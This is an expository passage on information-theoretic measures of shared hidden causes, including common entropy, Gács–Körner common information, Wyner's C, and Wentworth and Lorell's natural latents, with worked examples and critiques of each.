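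Kocaoglu and colleagues simulated X and Y with 20 values each, drawing 500 random distributions with a direct influence between X and Y and 500 without. The test was almost always right when the hidden cause had fewer than 20 values. When the cause had exactly 20 values, accuracy was nearly perfect below 3.5 bits of entropy. When it had more than 20, accuracy began to fall at around 3 bits. In this experiment, the test used the true upper limit on the cause's entropy as its threshold, which a researcher would not normally know.

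They then tried thresholds that depend only on the observables. As the number of values grew, a threshold 1 bit below the smaller of H(X) and H(Y) gave almost perfect accuracy. A threshold of 2 bits, or of half the smaller entropy, still detected direct influences but failed to recognize hidden causes acting alone.

The test on real data used eight attributes of 45,222 people in the Adult census dataset. For each pair, it kept a direct link if the smallest latent it found had at least 80% of the entropy of the lower-entropy attribute. The resulting network differed by one link from the network produced by a standard score-based method. That method's network is not known to be the true one, so the agreement is only weak evidence.

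The threshold also determined much of the result. Raising it from 80% to 100% removed every link, because a copy of the smaller attribute is always a mediator. By the listed entropies, the smallest latent for education and occupation has 77.7% of the smaller attribute's entropy, so the test drops that link, but it keeps the link between occupation and native country, where the figure is 81.0%. For family relationship and sex, the smallest latent has 0.910 bits, the same entropy as sex.

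### Later results

Javidian, Aggarwal and Jacob (2021), in *Quantum Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Common Causes*, tested the method on 41 pairs from the Tübingen database, in which one variable is known to influence the other. The method detected a direct influence in only 32% of the pairs with the 80% threshold, and in 49% with a 70% threshold. Their quantum version detected one in 83%. But every pair has a direct influence, so a rule that always reported one would score 100%. The comparison therefore cannot show that either method distinguishes pairs with a direct influence from pairs without one.

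For one of the pairs, altitude and temperature, the original method found no latent with a residual dependence below 0.174 bits, although a copy of altitude reduces it to zero. Finding the copy would not have changed the conclusion, because the copy's entropy is above the threshold. But the search's failure to find it shows that an unsuccessful search is poor evidence that no mediator exists.

Javidian and colleagues also simulated a purely direct influence by sending pairs of bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.4, through a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability. With the 80% threshold, the test gave the right answer at flip rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 but wrongly indicated a hidden common cause at 0.3 and 0.4.

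The formula for two bits explains these errors. At a flip rate of 0.3, a latent with 0.776 bits of entropy, just below the threshold of 0.777, mediates exactly between an input bit and its output. At 0.4, a latent with 0.567 bits is enough. The test fails even with a perfect search, because a weak direct influence can also have a small mediator.

### Should a likely cause be small?

Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *The most likely common cause*, assume that a common cause exists and ask which one is most likely. They object that the latent with the least entropy mixes deterministic and random effects, which they consider unrealistic without prior information to support it. In the noisy copy, for example, one value of the lopsided latent determines both bits and the other leaves both random.

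They also argue that a good common cause should predict X better than Y does, for either value of X. The lopsided latent does so only for X = 0. When it forces both bits to 0, it predicts X = 0 with certainty, while Y = 0 predicts this with probability 0.9. At its other value, it predicts X = 1 with probability 0.9, the same probability as Y = 1 gives. Wyner's latent predicts either value of X with probability 0.947.

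Their alternative is a modified likelihood. In the range they recommend, using it amounts to choosing, among mediators with a fixed number of values, the one with the largest H(Λ|X,Y), which is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X and Y are known. For the noisy copy and two values, this is Wyner's latent, which has the maximum entropy for a two-valued latent (1 bit) and carries the minimum information about X and Y for any mediator (0.873 bits).

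Reichenbach's example of two geysers that usually erupt together shows how the methods differ. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan give both geysers a 0.1 probability of being active, each a 0.01 probability of being active alone, and 0.88 to neither. Their method and common entropy imply these hidden causes:

| | Probability of the cause | Each geyser active with the cause | Each geyser active without it |
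|---|---|---|---|
| Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan's method | 0.113 | 0.941 | 0.004 |
| Least entropy | 0.100 | 1 | 0.011 |

Both methods find a rare event that almost always activates the geysers. Both latents reproduce the observed probabilities exactly, so only the data-collection record or a physical model could show whether the cause sometimes fails.

The alternative also has problems. Its user must choose the number of latent values, because randomly splitting values increases H(Λ|X,Y) without limit. To get a latent with as many zero probabilities as possible, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan recommend a different likelihood method rather than common entropy, but for two bits that method selects a copy of X or Y. A copy of X predicts X better than Y does, so their prediction standard does not exclude trivial latents.

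### When a small latent is evidence

A small latent is weak evidence of a hidden cause when the observables are only weakly dependent. If a table has no zeros and its variables are nearly independent, one latent value can cover most of the probability, and the latent can copy the observables in the remaining cases without adding much entropy. Any mediator's entropy is at least I(X;Y), so a small latent is stronger evidence when the mutual information is large and the smallest latent's entropy is still far below H(X) and H(Y). This requires observables with many values, because two binary observables leave little room between I(X;Y) and their own entropies unless the dependence is weak.

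Even then, a direct influence can have a small mediator. Suppose X is a drug dose with 20 equally likely levels and Y is a response with many values that depends only on whether the dose is in the upper half. X has 4.32 bits of entropy, but a latent that records which half the dose is in has 1 bit and mediates exactly. The test would report a hidden common cause, although the dose causes the response. Kumar and colleagues' results imply that the same error can occur whenever a small summary of X keeps everything relevant to Y, because common entropy cannot exceed the entropy of that summary.

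Kocaoglu and colleagues' simulations rarely produce such cases because they draw the distribution of Y at random for each value of X, but real mechanisms often respond to a few broad categories. According to Javidian and colleagues, the 2020 version of the method deals with a related problem by adding the assumption that if X influences Y only through a hidden intermediate variable, that variable has high entropy. The dose example violates this assumption if the body responds through a switch that is either on or off.

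The low-entropy assumption is most useful when outside knowledge supplies the limit. Suppose a gene with two variants is the only proposed common cause of two traits. The gene has three genotypes, so its entropy is at most 1.58 bits. If the mutual information between the traits were above 1.58 bits, we could rule out the gene as the full explanation without searching for a latent. Finding a mediator with less than 1.58 bits of entropy would leave the gene as a possible explanation, but a geneticist would still have to record the genotypes and check whether the traits are independent within each one.

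## Requiring each observable to reveal the latent

The constraints so far limit how much a latent can contain. Redundancy limits where its contents can come from, because each observable alone must reveal the latent. For two observables the condition is

H(Λ|X) = 0 and H(Λ|Y) = 0,

which means that Λ = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bicycle and the latent is the bicycle's color, which anyone can read off from a single patch. A scratch that appears in only one patch can't be part of the latent.

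A copy of both observables usually fails this condition. Its entropy given X is H(X,Y|X) = H(Y|X), which is zero only if X determines Y. Likewise, its entropy given Y is zero only if Y determines X. The copy therefore passes only when X and Y are relabelings of each other. A copy of X alone fails unless Y determines X. It fails in the noisy copy example, where 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X remain given Y.

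A constant latent trivially satisfies redundancy, because every observable reveals it whatever the distribution, but it explains none of the dependence. While mediation still holds after adding details of a single observable to the latent Λ, redundancy still holds after discarding details from Λ, because any function of Λ can be computed from Λ. Redundancy is therefore useful only when the latent is also required to contain as much information as possible.

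### The common part of two sets of labels

Peter Gács and János Körner proposed such a combination in 1973:

K(X;Y) = max H(Λ), over all Λ with H(Λ|X) = H(Λ|Y) = 0.

The latent that attains the maximum is the Gács–Körner common part. Karakasis and Saad illustrate it with two perception systems at a road intersection that label the same objects but use different sets of labels. Someone wants to translate both sets into a common one, so that the two translations always agree. Translating every label as "object" would work, but the goal is the finest common labeling. Here is a version with invented probabilities:

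| | Sedan | SUV | Tanker | Camper | Coach | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information*, find the common part by drawing a graph in which each label is a point and a line connects two labels if both can apply to the same object. "Car" connects to "sedan" and "SUV", which have no other connections. "Truck" connects to "tanker" and "camper", "camper" also connects to "bus", and "bus" connects to "coach". "Person" connects only to "pedestrian". The table therefore has three blocks: light vehicles, heavy vehicles and people.

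The block is the common part because each system's label determines it and every redundant latent is a function of it. The second condition holds because f(x) must equal g(y) whenever x and y can occur together, so a redundant latent keeps the same value along every line and throughout each block. The common part is therefore unique apart from the names of its values. The blocks have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so K is 1.5 bits. Finding the blocks takes little more than one pass through the nonzero cells, whereas finding the nonnegative rank or C is hard in general.

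### How K relates to mutual information

For any redundant latent,

I(X;Y) = I(X,Λ;Y) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ) = H(Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The first step holds because X determines Λ, and the last because Y does. Each bit in a redundant latent therefore removes exactly one bit of dependence. It follows that

K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y),

with equality exactly when X and Y are independent given the common part. This is also the condition under which Wyner's C equals the mutual information, so all three quantities then agree.

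In the example, the mutual information is 1.7 bits. The 0.2 bits missing from K come from the heavy vehicles, because "tanker" implies "truck" and "coach" implies "bus". Someone who knows only that the object is a heavy vehicle can still learn about one system's label from the other's.

Salamatian and colleagues use the common part for compression. Each system splits its label into the block and the position within the block, and only one of them sends the block. For the table above, this takes 2.62 bits per object. Compressing each system's labels separately takes 4.12 bits, and the theoretical minimum is 2.42. The excess over the minimum is the residual dependence, as in the Gray–Wyner network. But here neither system needs access to the other's labels, and the receiver recovers both without error.

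### One rare pair can merge two blocks

Campers make up only 5% of the objects, but they alone connect "truck" with "bus". If equal numbers of tankers and coaches replaced them, the heavy vehicles would split into two blocks and K would rise to 1.75 bits. Even one camper in a million objects would prevent the split, since K depends on which cells are zero, not on how small the others are.

If every cell of a table is positive, every value of X connects to every value of Y, so there is only one block and K is zero. The noisy copy's table has only positive cells, so its common part is a constant even though the two bits share 0.531 bits of mutual information.

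The same is true of two normal variables with any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose they had a common part that was not constant. Some event about its value would then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and it would occur exactly when X fell in some set A and also exactly when Y fell in some set B. X falling in A while Y fell outside B would therefore have probability zero. But it has positive probability because the joint density is positive everywhere, so no such common part exists. At a correlation of 0.999, the mutual information is 4.48 bits and K is still zero.

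*Assisted Common Information with Applications to Secure Two-Party Computation* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2010) shows how abruptly K can change. Its example amounts to the earlier one with a shared coin toss and two private ones, where K = 1. If one person misreads the shared toss with any small positive probability, K drops to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.989 bits at an error rate of 0.001.

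Longer sequences do not help. Suppose one observer sees many draws of X, another sees the matching draws of Y, and each computes a value from their own sequence. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Gács and Körner proved that the observers can agree on only K bits per draw, even if they may disagree with any fixed probability below 1. Their proof measures the shared value by the length of a fixed-length code. The result fails for a later version that measures it by entropy, because the observers can exploit the allowed disagreement. The first can report her whole sequence in 10% of cases and a constant otherwise, while the second always reports the constant. They disagree at most 10% of the time, but her reports have an entropy of about a tenth of H(X) per draw.

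Sampling adds another difficulty, because a rare cell may be empty in the data. With a misreading rate of 0.001, a sample of 500 draws has a 0.61 probability of containing no misreading, and K computed from that sample is then normally 1 bit. With 5,000 draws, the probability is below 0.01. The problem is worse for finely measured variables. If no value repeats in 1,000 rows, every row forms its own block, and K is almost 10 bits even when the measurements are independent. The common part is then the row number, which also leaves zero residual dependence in any sample.

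Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, regard the strictness of K as an advantage. They consider two readings of one fair bit, with small, correlated noise in each. If the noise is normal with a correlation of 0.99, the mutual information is about 3.8 bits, of which 2.8 concern the noise. K is meant to keep only the bit, which a threshold recovers from either reading. But the threshold can be free of errors only if the noise is bounded. With normal noise, however small, every pair of readings is possible, so K is zero and even this example needs some tolerance for error.

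### Allowing a small error

The simplest relaxation requires H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for each observable. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (Salamatian, Cohen and Médard, 2016) starts from a table with two blocks of probability ½ and adds one rare cell that connects them, which reduces K from 1 bit to zero. If the rare cell has probability 0.01, a tolerance of 0.081 bits is enough to restore the original two-block latent.

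The forum post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of the observable equals the latent with high probability. For discrete latents it does, because the best guess from Xi is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|Xi)/2, with entropy in bits. The converse is false, so low conditional entropy is the stricter requirement. For example, if a guess is right 99% of the time but the latent otherwise takes one of 2^1000 equally likely values, the conditional entropy is about 10 bits.

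A tolerance also lets trivial latents back in. Any latent whose entropy is at most ε satisfies the relaxed condition, even the result of a heavily biased coin toss unrelated to the data. A large tolerance admits copies. The expansion of residual dependence gives

H(Λ) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y),

so a latent that meets the tolerance has at most I(X;Y) + 2ε bits of entropy. For the noisy copy with ε = 0.469, the limit is 1.469 bits, and the copy of both bits reaches it. The smallest tolerance that admits a copy of X therefore makes the copy of both bits the optimal latent.

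Salamatian and colleagues avoid latents unrelated to the data by considering only functions f(X) and g(Y). They also replace the tolerance with a price λ and maximize

H(f(X)) − λ H(f(X)|g(Y)).

When the penalty weight λ is above a threshold that depends on the table, the solution is the exact common part. When λ is 1 or less, a copy of X is always optimal, because the objective equals (1 − λ)H(f(X)) + λI(f(X);g(Y)), and both terms are largest when f and g copy X and Y. For the noisy copy, a copy of X remains optimal up to λ = 1/0.469, or about 2.13, and a constant is optimal above that, so no value of λ selects anything between the two.

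Maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y, is another measure of how close two observables come to having a common part. Karakasis and Saad report a theorem by Hans Witsenhausen that, under mild conditions, K is positive exactly when maximal correlation is 1. The noisy copy has a maximal correlation of 0.8, and a normal pair with correlation ρ has |ρ|. Unlike K, maximal correlation falls gradually as noise increases, but it is a poor indicator of how much the observables share. A block with a probability of one in a thousand makes it 1 but adds only about 0.01 bits to K.

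### When the observables leave the latent uncertain

Some latents can't meet any tolerance on their entropy given each observable, even though every observable seems to reveal them. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the observables are two batches of 1,000 flips. Whether more than half of the first batch came up heads is almost redundant, since the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about it. The bias is a real number, so its entropy given either batch is infinite, although each batch locates it to within a few percentage points.

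Stochastic redundancy allows the latent to stay uncertain as long as each observable gives all the available information about it:

I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 and I(Λ;X|Y) = 0.

Once someone knows X, learning Y doesn't change the probabilities for Λ, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The earlier, stricter condition is deterministic redundancy. The errors of the two versions differ by the uncertainty that remains when both observables are known:

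H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y).

Deterministic redundancy therefore implies stochastic redundancy. The converse fails because, as the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out, the stochastic conditions allow any amount of irrelevant noise in the latent. For the noisy copy, the errors in bits are:

| Latent | H(Λ\|X) | H(Λ\|Y) | I(Λ;Y\|X) | I(Λ;X\|Y) |
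|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wyner's halfway latent | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Copy of both bits | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The unrelated coin satisfies stochastic redundancy exactly and has an entropy of 1 bit. Maximizing entropy would therefore favor noise, so content here must mean information about the observables.

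The exact condition is no less fragile when the latent can be random. Stochastic redundancy requires P(λ|x) = P(λ|y) for every pair that can occur. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran apply this equality along the edges of the graph to show that the distribution of Λ is the same throughout each block. Λ can therefore depend on the observables only through the block they fall in, and it carries at most K bits about them. For the noisy copy, it carries no information about them.

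Kleinman and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition. They require only that P(λ|x) = P(λ|y) for every possible pair (x, y), and they maximize I(X;Λ). The XOR of two independent fair bits satisfies this condition but not stochastic redundancy, though its I(X;Λ) is zero. By the argument about blocks, the maximum under their condition is again K.

The stochastic version is easier to approximate, because a neural network can gradually reduce the difference between two probability distributions. Kleinman and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a distribution over latent values and then reconstructs the input, on pairs of computer-generated images of an object. Both images in a pair had the same shape, size and viewing angle, but each had its own random colors for the floor, wall and object. A penalty on the KL divergence between the two encodings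 kept each image's private details out of the shared latent, and separate private latents held those details. They note that an identity map would solve the task without the penalty.

The shared latent contained at least 1.98 of the 2 bits about shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits about size and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits about angle, and no measurable information about the colors. The network's estimate of the shared information was less accurate, at 15.0 bits when the true value was 8.9. The images contained no sensor noise, so an exact common part existed by construction. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method chooses a latent when K is zero.

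The two batches of coin flips are such a case, since any two sequences of results can occur together. Each batch carries about 4.4 bits of information about the bias. A second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Longer batches carry more information, but this error stays near half a bit, so the bias is approximately redundant only in the sense that the error is small relative to the information each batch carries.

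### Any one observable, or all but one

Strong redundancy requires every observable to reveal the latent by itself, so H(Λ|Xi) = 0 for every i. Weak redundancy requires only that any n − 1 of the n observables together determine the latent. The two conditions are identical when there are two observables. When there are more, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy but not the reverse.

The block method works for both strong and weak redundancy. It starts by listing every pattern of observable values that has positive probability. For strong redundancy, it connects two patterns whenever they agree on at least one observable, because that observable alone must give the same latent value for both. For weak redundancy, it connects them only when they agree on all observables but one. Each connected group is one value of the most detailed latent that satisfies the condition.

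In the three-bit parity distribution, the possible patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of them agree on exactly one bit, so strong redundancy puts them all in one group and allows only a constant latent. Weak redundancy puts each pattern in its own group, so the most detailed latent it allows is a copy of all three bits, with 2 bits of entropy. It allows this copy because any two of the bits determine the third. More generally, weak redundancy allows a full copy whenever each observable can be computed from the others.

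Strong redundancy can exclude too much. Adding an observable can shrink the common part but never enlarge it, whereas it never lowers Wyner's C. If one patch of the picture shows only the road, the bicycle's color is no longer redundant, even if every other patch shows it.

The stochastic versions can differ just as much. If each of 1,000 flips of the coin is a separate observable, together they carry about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, while a single flip carries 0.28. The strong error is therefore about 4.1 bits. The weak error is only about 0.0007 bits, because the last flip adds almost no information about the bias beyond what the other 999 provide. Grouping the flips reduces the strong error to about 0.5 bits with two batches of 500, or about ½ log₂ 10 (1.7 bits) with ten batches of 100. Whether the bias counts as redundant depends on how the researcher divides the data into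 observables.

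## Requiring both conditions at once: natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so a precise measurement of either chunk reveals it. Given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about the motion in the other. Redundancy rules out mediators that contain too much, such as a copy of one chunk, and mediation rules out redundant latents that contain too little, such as a constant.

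### Every mediator determines every redundant latent

In the exact case of the main theorem, a redundant latent R is a function of any mediator Λ, even if the two come from different models. Redundancy means that R = f(X) = g(Y). Given Λ, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ, so it can take only one value for each value of Λ.

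For the approximate case, we can reuse an inequality from the discussion of redundancy:

H(R) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

It holds for every joint distribution, so it also holds within each value of Λ. Averaging over those values gives

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(R|X,Λ) + H(R|Y,Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

The second step holds because extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. If the mediation error is ε_med and neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the entropy of R given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound by manipulating causal diagrams.

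The proof uses only how each latent relates to the observables, so it holds however Λ and R are related. With more than two observables, it applies to any two of them, provided each one reveals R.

No smaller bound works in general. In the noisy copy, let Λ be a constant and R a copy of X. The constant leaves 0.531 bits of dependence between X and Y, X determines R, and Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about R. These add up to a bound of exactly 1 bit, which equals the uncertainty about R given Λ.

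### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Λ is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch, that is, whether most of its flips came up heads.

The bias is an exact mediator. The first batch determines R, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins with a bias close to ½. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about R, given the bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true value is about 0.041 bits, which is lower still because the bias predicts the first batch better than another batch of flips does.

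The median is not a natural latent. It has 1 bit of entropy, while the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, so about 2.9 bits of dependence remain once the median is known.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

Suppose N is an exact natural latent. Since N is redundant, every mediator determines it, so N is the smallest mediator. N is also a mediator itself, so it determines every redundant latent and is the largest of those. Any two such latents for the same observables therefore determine each other, which makes them the same variable up to relabeling.

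When an exact natural latent N exists, all four constraints select it. N is a function of every other mediator, so no mediator has fewer values, less entropy or less information about the observables. N is also the Gács–Körner common part, because no redundant latent is more detailed.

If two latents each have mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε, knowing either one leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with the latents' entropy. For the noisy copy, a constant and a copy of X both count as natural at a tolerance of 0.54 bits, although the constant contains no information and the copy contains one bit.

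The smallest mediator in this sense is defined differently from the mediator of least entropy, but *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a forum post on how to search for natural latents, offers a proof that the two are equivalent. Let M be a mediator that every other mediator determines, and let Z be a mediator of least entropy. Z determines M, so H(Z|M) = H(Z) − H(M), and this difference cannot be positive because Z has the least entropy. M and Z therefore determine each other.

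The proof is correct, but it assumes that M exists. The noisy copy has no such M, because M would have to be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, and only constants are both. The lopsided latent still has the least entropy of all mediators. A search for the lowest-entropy mediator always returns a latent, and only a separate redundancy check shows whether other mediators determine it.

### Why one agent's latent must be redundant

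Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from a version of it in which Alice and Bob assign the same distribution to X and Y, but each explains the dependence between them with their own mediator. Alice wants a guarantee that her mediator is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

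If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of any mediator Bob could use, so Bob's latent need not be natural. The converse uses the trivial latents. A copy of X is always a mediator, so Bob may choose Λ = X, and Alice's latent must then be a function of X. Bob may also choose Λ = Y, so her latent must be a function of Y as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. The argument also holds approximately. If Alice's latent must have at most ε bits of entropy given any mediator Bob could use, then each of its redundancy errors is at most ε.

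One could object that Alice doesn't need to guard against agents who copy one of the observables, because nobody models the world that way. Wentworth and Lorell's necessity claim applies only when there are no further constraints, and adding them can change the answer. In the earlier distribution of three noisy bits, limiting the latent to two values leaves only one possible mediator. If Alice and Bob both accept that limit, they will assign the same probabilities to the mediator's values for every pattern of bits. Yet the mediator is not redundant, since any one bit leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it. A constraint that both agents accept can therefore replace the redundancy condition, but Alice has to know that Bob accepts it.

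The theorem guarantees a function only from Bob's latent to Alice's, since Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. It also does not show how to find that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They see another use for the theorem in science, where a later theory may keep the predictions of an earlier one but explain them with new hidden variables. A natural latent of the old theory would be a function of the new variables, as long as these fully explain the dependence between the same two parts of the world.

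### When an exact natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables X and Y satisfy a deterministic constraint, f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1, and are independent given the shared value. Redundancy requires the constraint, and mediation requires the independence. Conversely, when both hold, the shared value is a natural latent.

The earlier example with one shared coin toss and two private ones meets this condition. The vehicle labels do not, because they remain dependent within the block of heavy vehicles. If X and Y are independent, the constant is a natural latent, which is the correct result because there is no dependence to explain.

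Real examples are nearly always approximate. Besides the gas, Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. Suppose that over a long time, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The first and last states then almost certainly share that component and are nearly independent given it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this example, like the gas, as an intuition and do not calculate its errors.

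### The remainder an exact mediator leaves

How small can the errors be when no exact natural latent exists? For stochastic redundancy, the identity given earlier for mediators leads to an exact answer. It is a special case of a rule for every latent, which starts from the two ways the chain rule splits what the pair reveals about Λ:

I(X,Y;Λ) = I(Y;Λ) + I(X;Λ|Y) = I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ|X).

Solving for the two redundancy errors and adding them gives

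I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X) = 2 I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).

The expansion of residual dependence for two observables is

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ) + I(X,Y;Λ).

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the separate terms for X and Y:

I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a post that connects natural latents with classical results on common information, derives this rule, which holds for every distribution. For an exact mediator, the last term is zero. Since the mutual information is fixed, the exact mediator with the least total redundancy error is Wyner's, which carries the least information about the observables, and its total error is C − I(X;Y).

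Among exact mediators, minimizing information and requiring redundancy rank every candidate identically, as long as the redundancy is stochastic and only the total of its two errors counts. For the noisy copy, the smallest total any exact mediator can achieve is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

For two normal variables with correlation ρ, subtracting the mutual information from the formula for C leaves

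C − I(X;Y) = log₂(1 + ρ).

The remainder grows as the variables become more alike, approaching 1 bit, or half a bit for each variable, as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because the variables are identical and a copy of either is redundant. The coin's bias follows the same pattern, with an error of about half a bit for each batch of flips.

Accepting some residual dependence lowers the remainder. With a mediation error of γ, the least total is Cγ − I(X;Y) + γ, where Cγ is the relaxed version of Wyner's measure. The post combines this with Sula and Gastpar's formula for normal variables. If α is again the correlation that a mediation error of γ leaves, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

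½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ)/(1 + α) ],

and a symmetric normal latent reaches this limit for both variables at once. At ρ = 0.9 the limits are:

| Mediation error allowed (bits) | Least redundancy error for each variable (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.20 | 0 |

Raising the allowed mediation error from zero to 0.01 bits reduces each redundancy error by 0.08 bits. The mediation and redundancy errors are equal when α = ρ/(1 + ρ). Each is then 0.183 bits, so no latent for this pair satisfies both conditions to within a smaller error. As ρ approaches 1, this minimum error rises to ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits.

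*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This is true of normal variables, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much information the observers share. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the mutual information is 0.208 bits and an exact mediator leaves a remainder of 0.292 bits for each variable, which is more than the two variables share. At ρ = 0.999, they share 4.48 bits and the remainder is 0.5 bits each, so most of the shared information is available from either variable alone.

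Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran had already studied the same three quantities in their work on assisted common information. There, a helper who sees both sequences sends a message to each observer so that the two can agree on a shared latent. The first message must supply I(Y;Λ|X) bits per draw, the second must supply I(X;Λ|Y), and the latent leaves I(X;Y|Λ) bits of dependence. If the residual dependence must be zero, the identity above shows that the two messages need C − I(X;Y) bits in total. If there are no messages, the best latent is the common part, which leaves I(X;Y) − K(X;Y) bits of dependence. For the noisy copy, removing all residual dependence takes 0.342 bits of messages, and sending no messages leaves 0.531 bits of dependence. An exact natural latent would make all three quantities zero.

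### Searching under an entropy budget

Minimizing several errors at once is awkward. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes the simpler target of maximizing the sum of I(Xi;Λ) while holding the latent's entropy fixed. It claims that this optimizes mediation and redundancy together, with no trade-off between them at a given entropy.

For deterministic redundancy the claim is correct as long as only the total error matters, because

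Σ H(Λ|Xi) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ).

With H(Λ) fixed, a larger sum means a smaller total error. The expansion of the mediation error subtracts the same sum but also adds I(X;Λ). If the latent is a function of the observables, I(X;Λ) equals H(Λ), which is fixed, so the sum again determines the error. If the latent is partly random, I(X;Λ) can be anything up to H(Λ) and can differ between latents with the same entropy, so the sum alone doesn't determine the mediation error.

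In the noisy copy, a copy of X and Wyner's halfway latent both have 1 bit of entropy and mediate perfectly, but their sums are 1.531 and 1.404 bits. A perfect mediator therefore need not have the largest sum. A worse mediator can also have a larger sum than a perfect one. Let Λ be 1 when at least one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. This latent has 0.993 bits of entropy and a sum of 1.517 bits, but it leaves 0.007 bits of residual dependence. The lopsided latent fits the same entropy budget with 0.991 bits and leaves no residual dependence, but its sum is only 1.479 bits.

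The argument works if we hold the information I(X;Λ) fixed instead of the entropy and use the stochastic redundancy condition. For two observables, the total redundancy error and the mediation error are then each a constant minus the same sum, whether the latent is random or a function of the data.

Both versions need the budget, because without a limit on the latent, a copy of all the observables gives the largest possible sum. The post describes how the latent's entropy affects the two conditions. Entropy can rise to that of the largest redundant latent without reducing redundancy, and raising it above that of the smallest mediator need not improve mediation. The conditions trade off between these two limits, which coincide when an exact natural latent exists. For the noisy copy, the limits are 0 and 0.991 bits, so the result depends almost entirely on the budget.

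### Does a random natural latent imply a computable one?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires deterministic redundancy, but many plausible latents, such as the coin's bias, satisfy only the stochastic version. The bias has infinite entropy given either batch, so the theorem does not imply that another mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent approximately satisfies mediation and stochastic redundancy, some other latent approximately satisfies mediation and deterministic redundancy.

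For the coin, one such latent records which of 16 equal intervals between 0 and 1 contains the first batch's proportion of heads. The second batch leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about this record, and the record leaves about 0.60 bits of dependence between the batches. These errors add up to 1.3 bits, compared with 1.0 for the bias itself. The conjecture is that something similar is possible for every distribution.

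In August 2025, after offering a $500 bounty for an answer, they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with an argument that the errors grow by a factor of at most nine. Its first step was to resample the latent, which means discarding Λ and drawing a new latent Λ′ from P(Λ|Y) without using X, as *Resampling conserves redundancy approximately* explains. Someone who knows Y then learns nothing more about Λ′ from X, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. The post claimed that the other error stays within a fixed multiple of the original errors.

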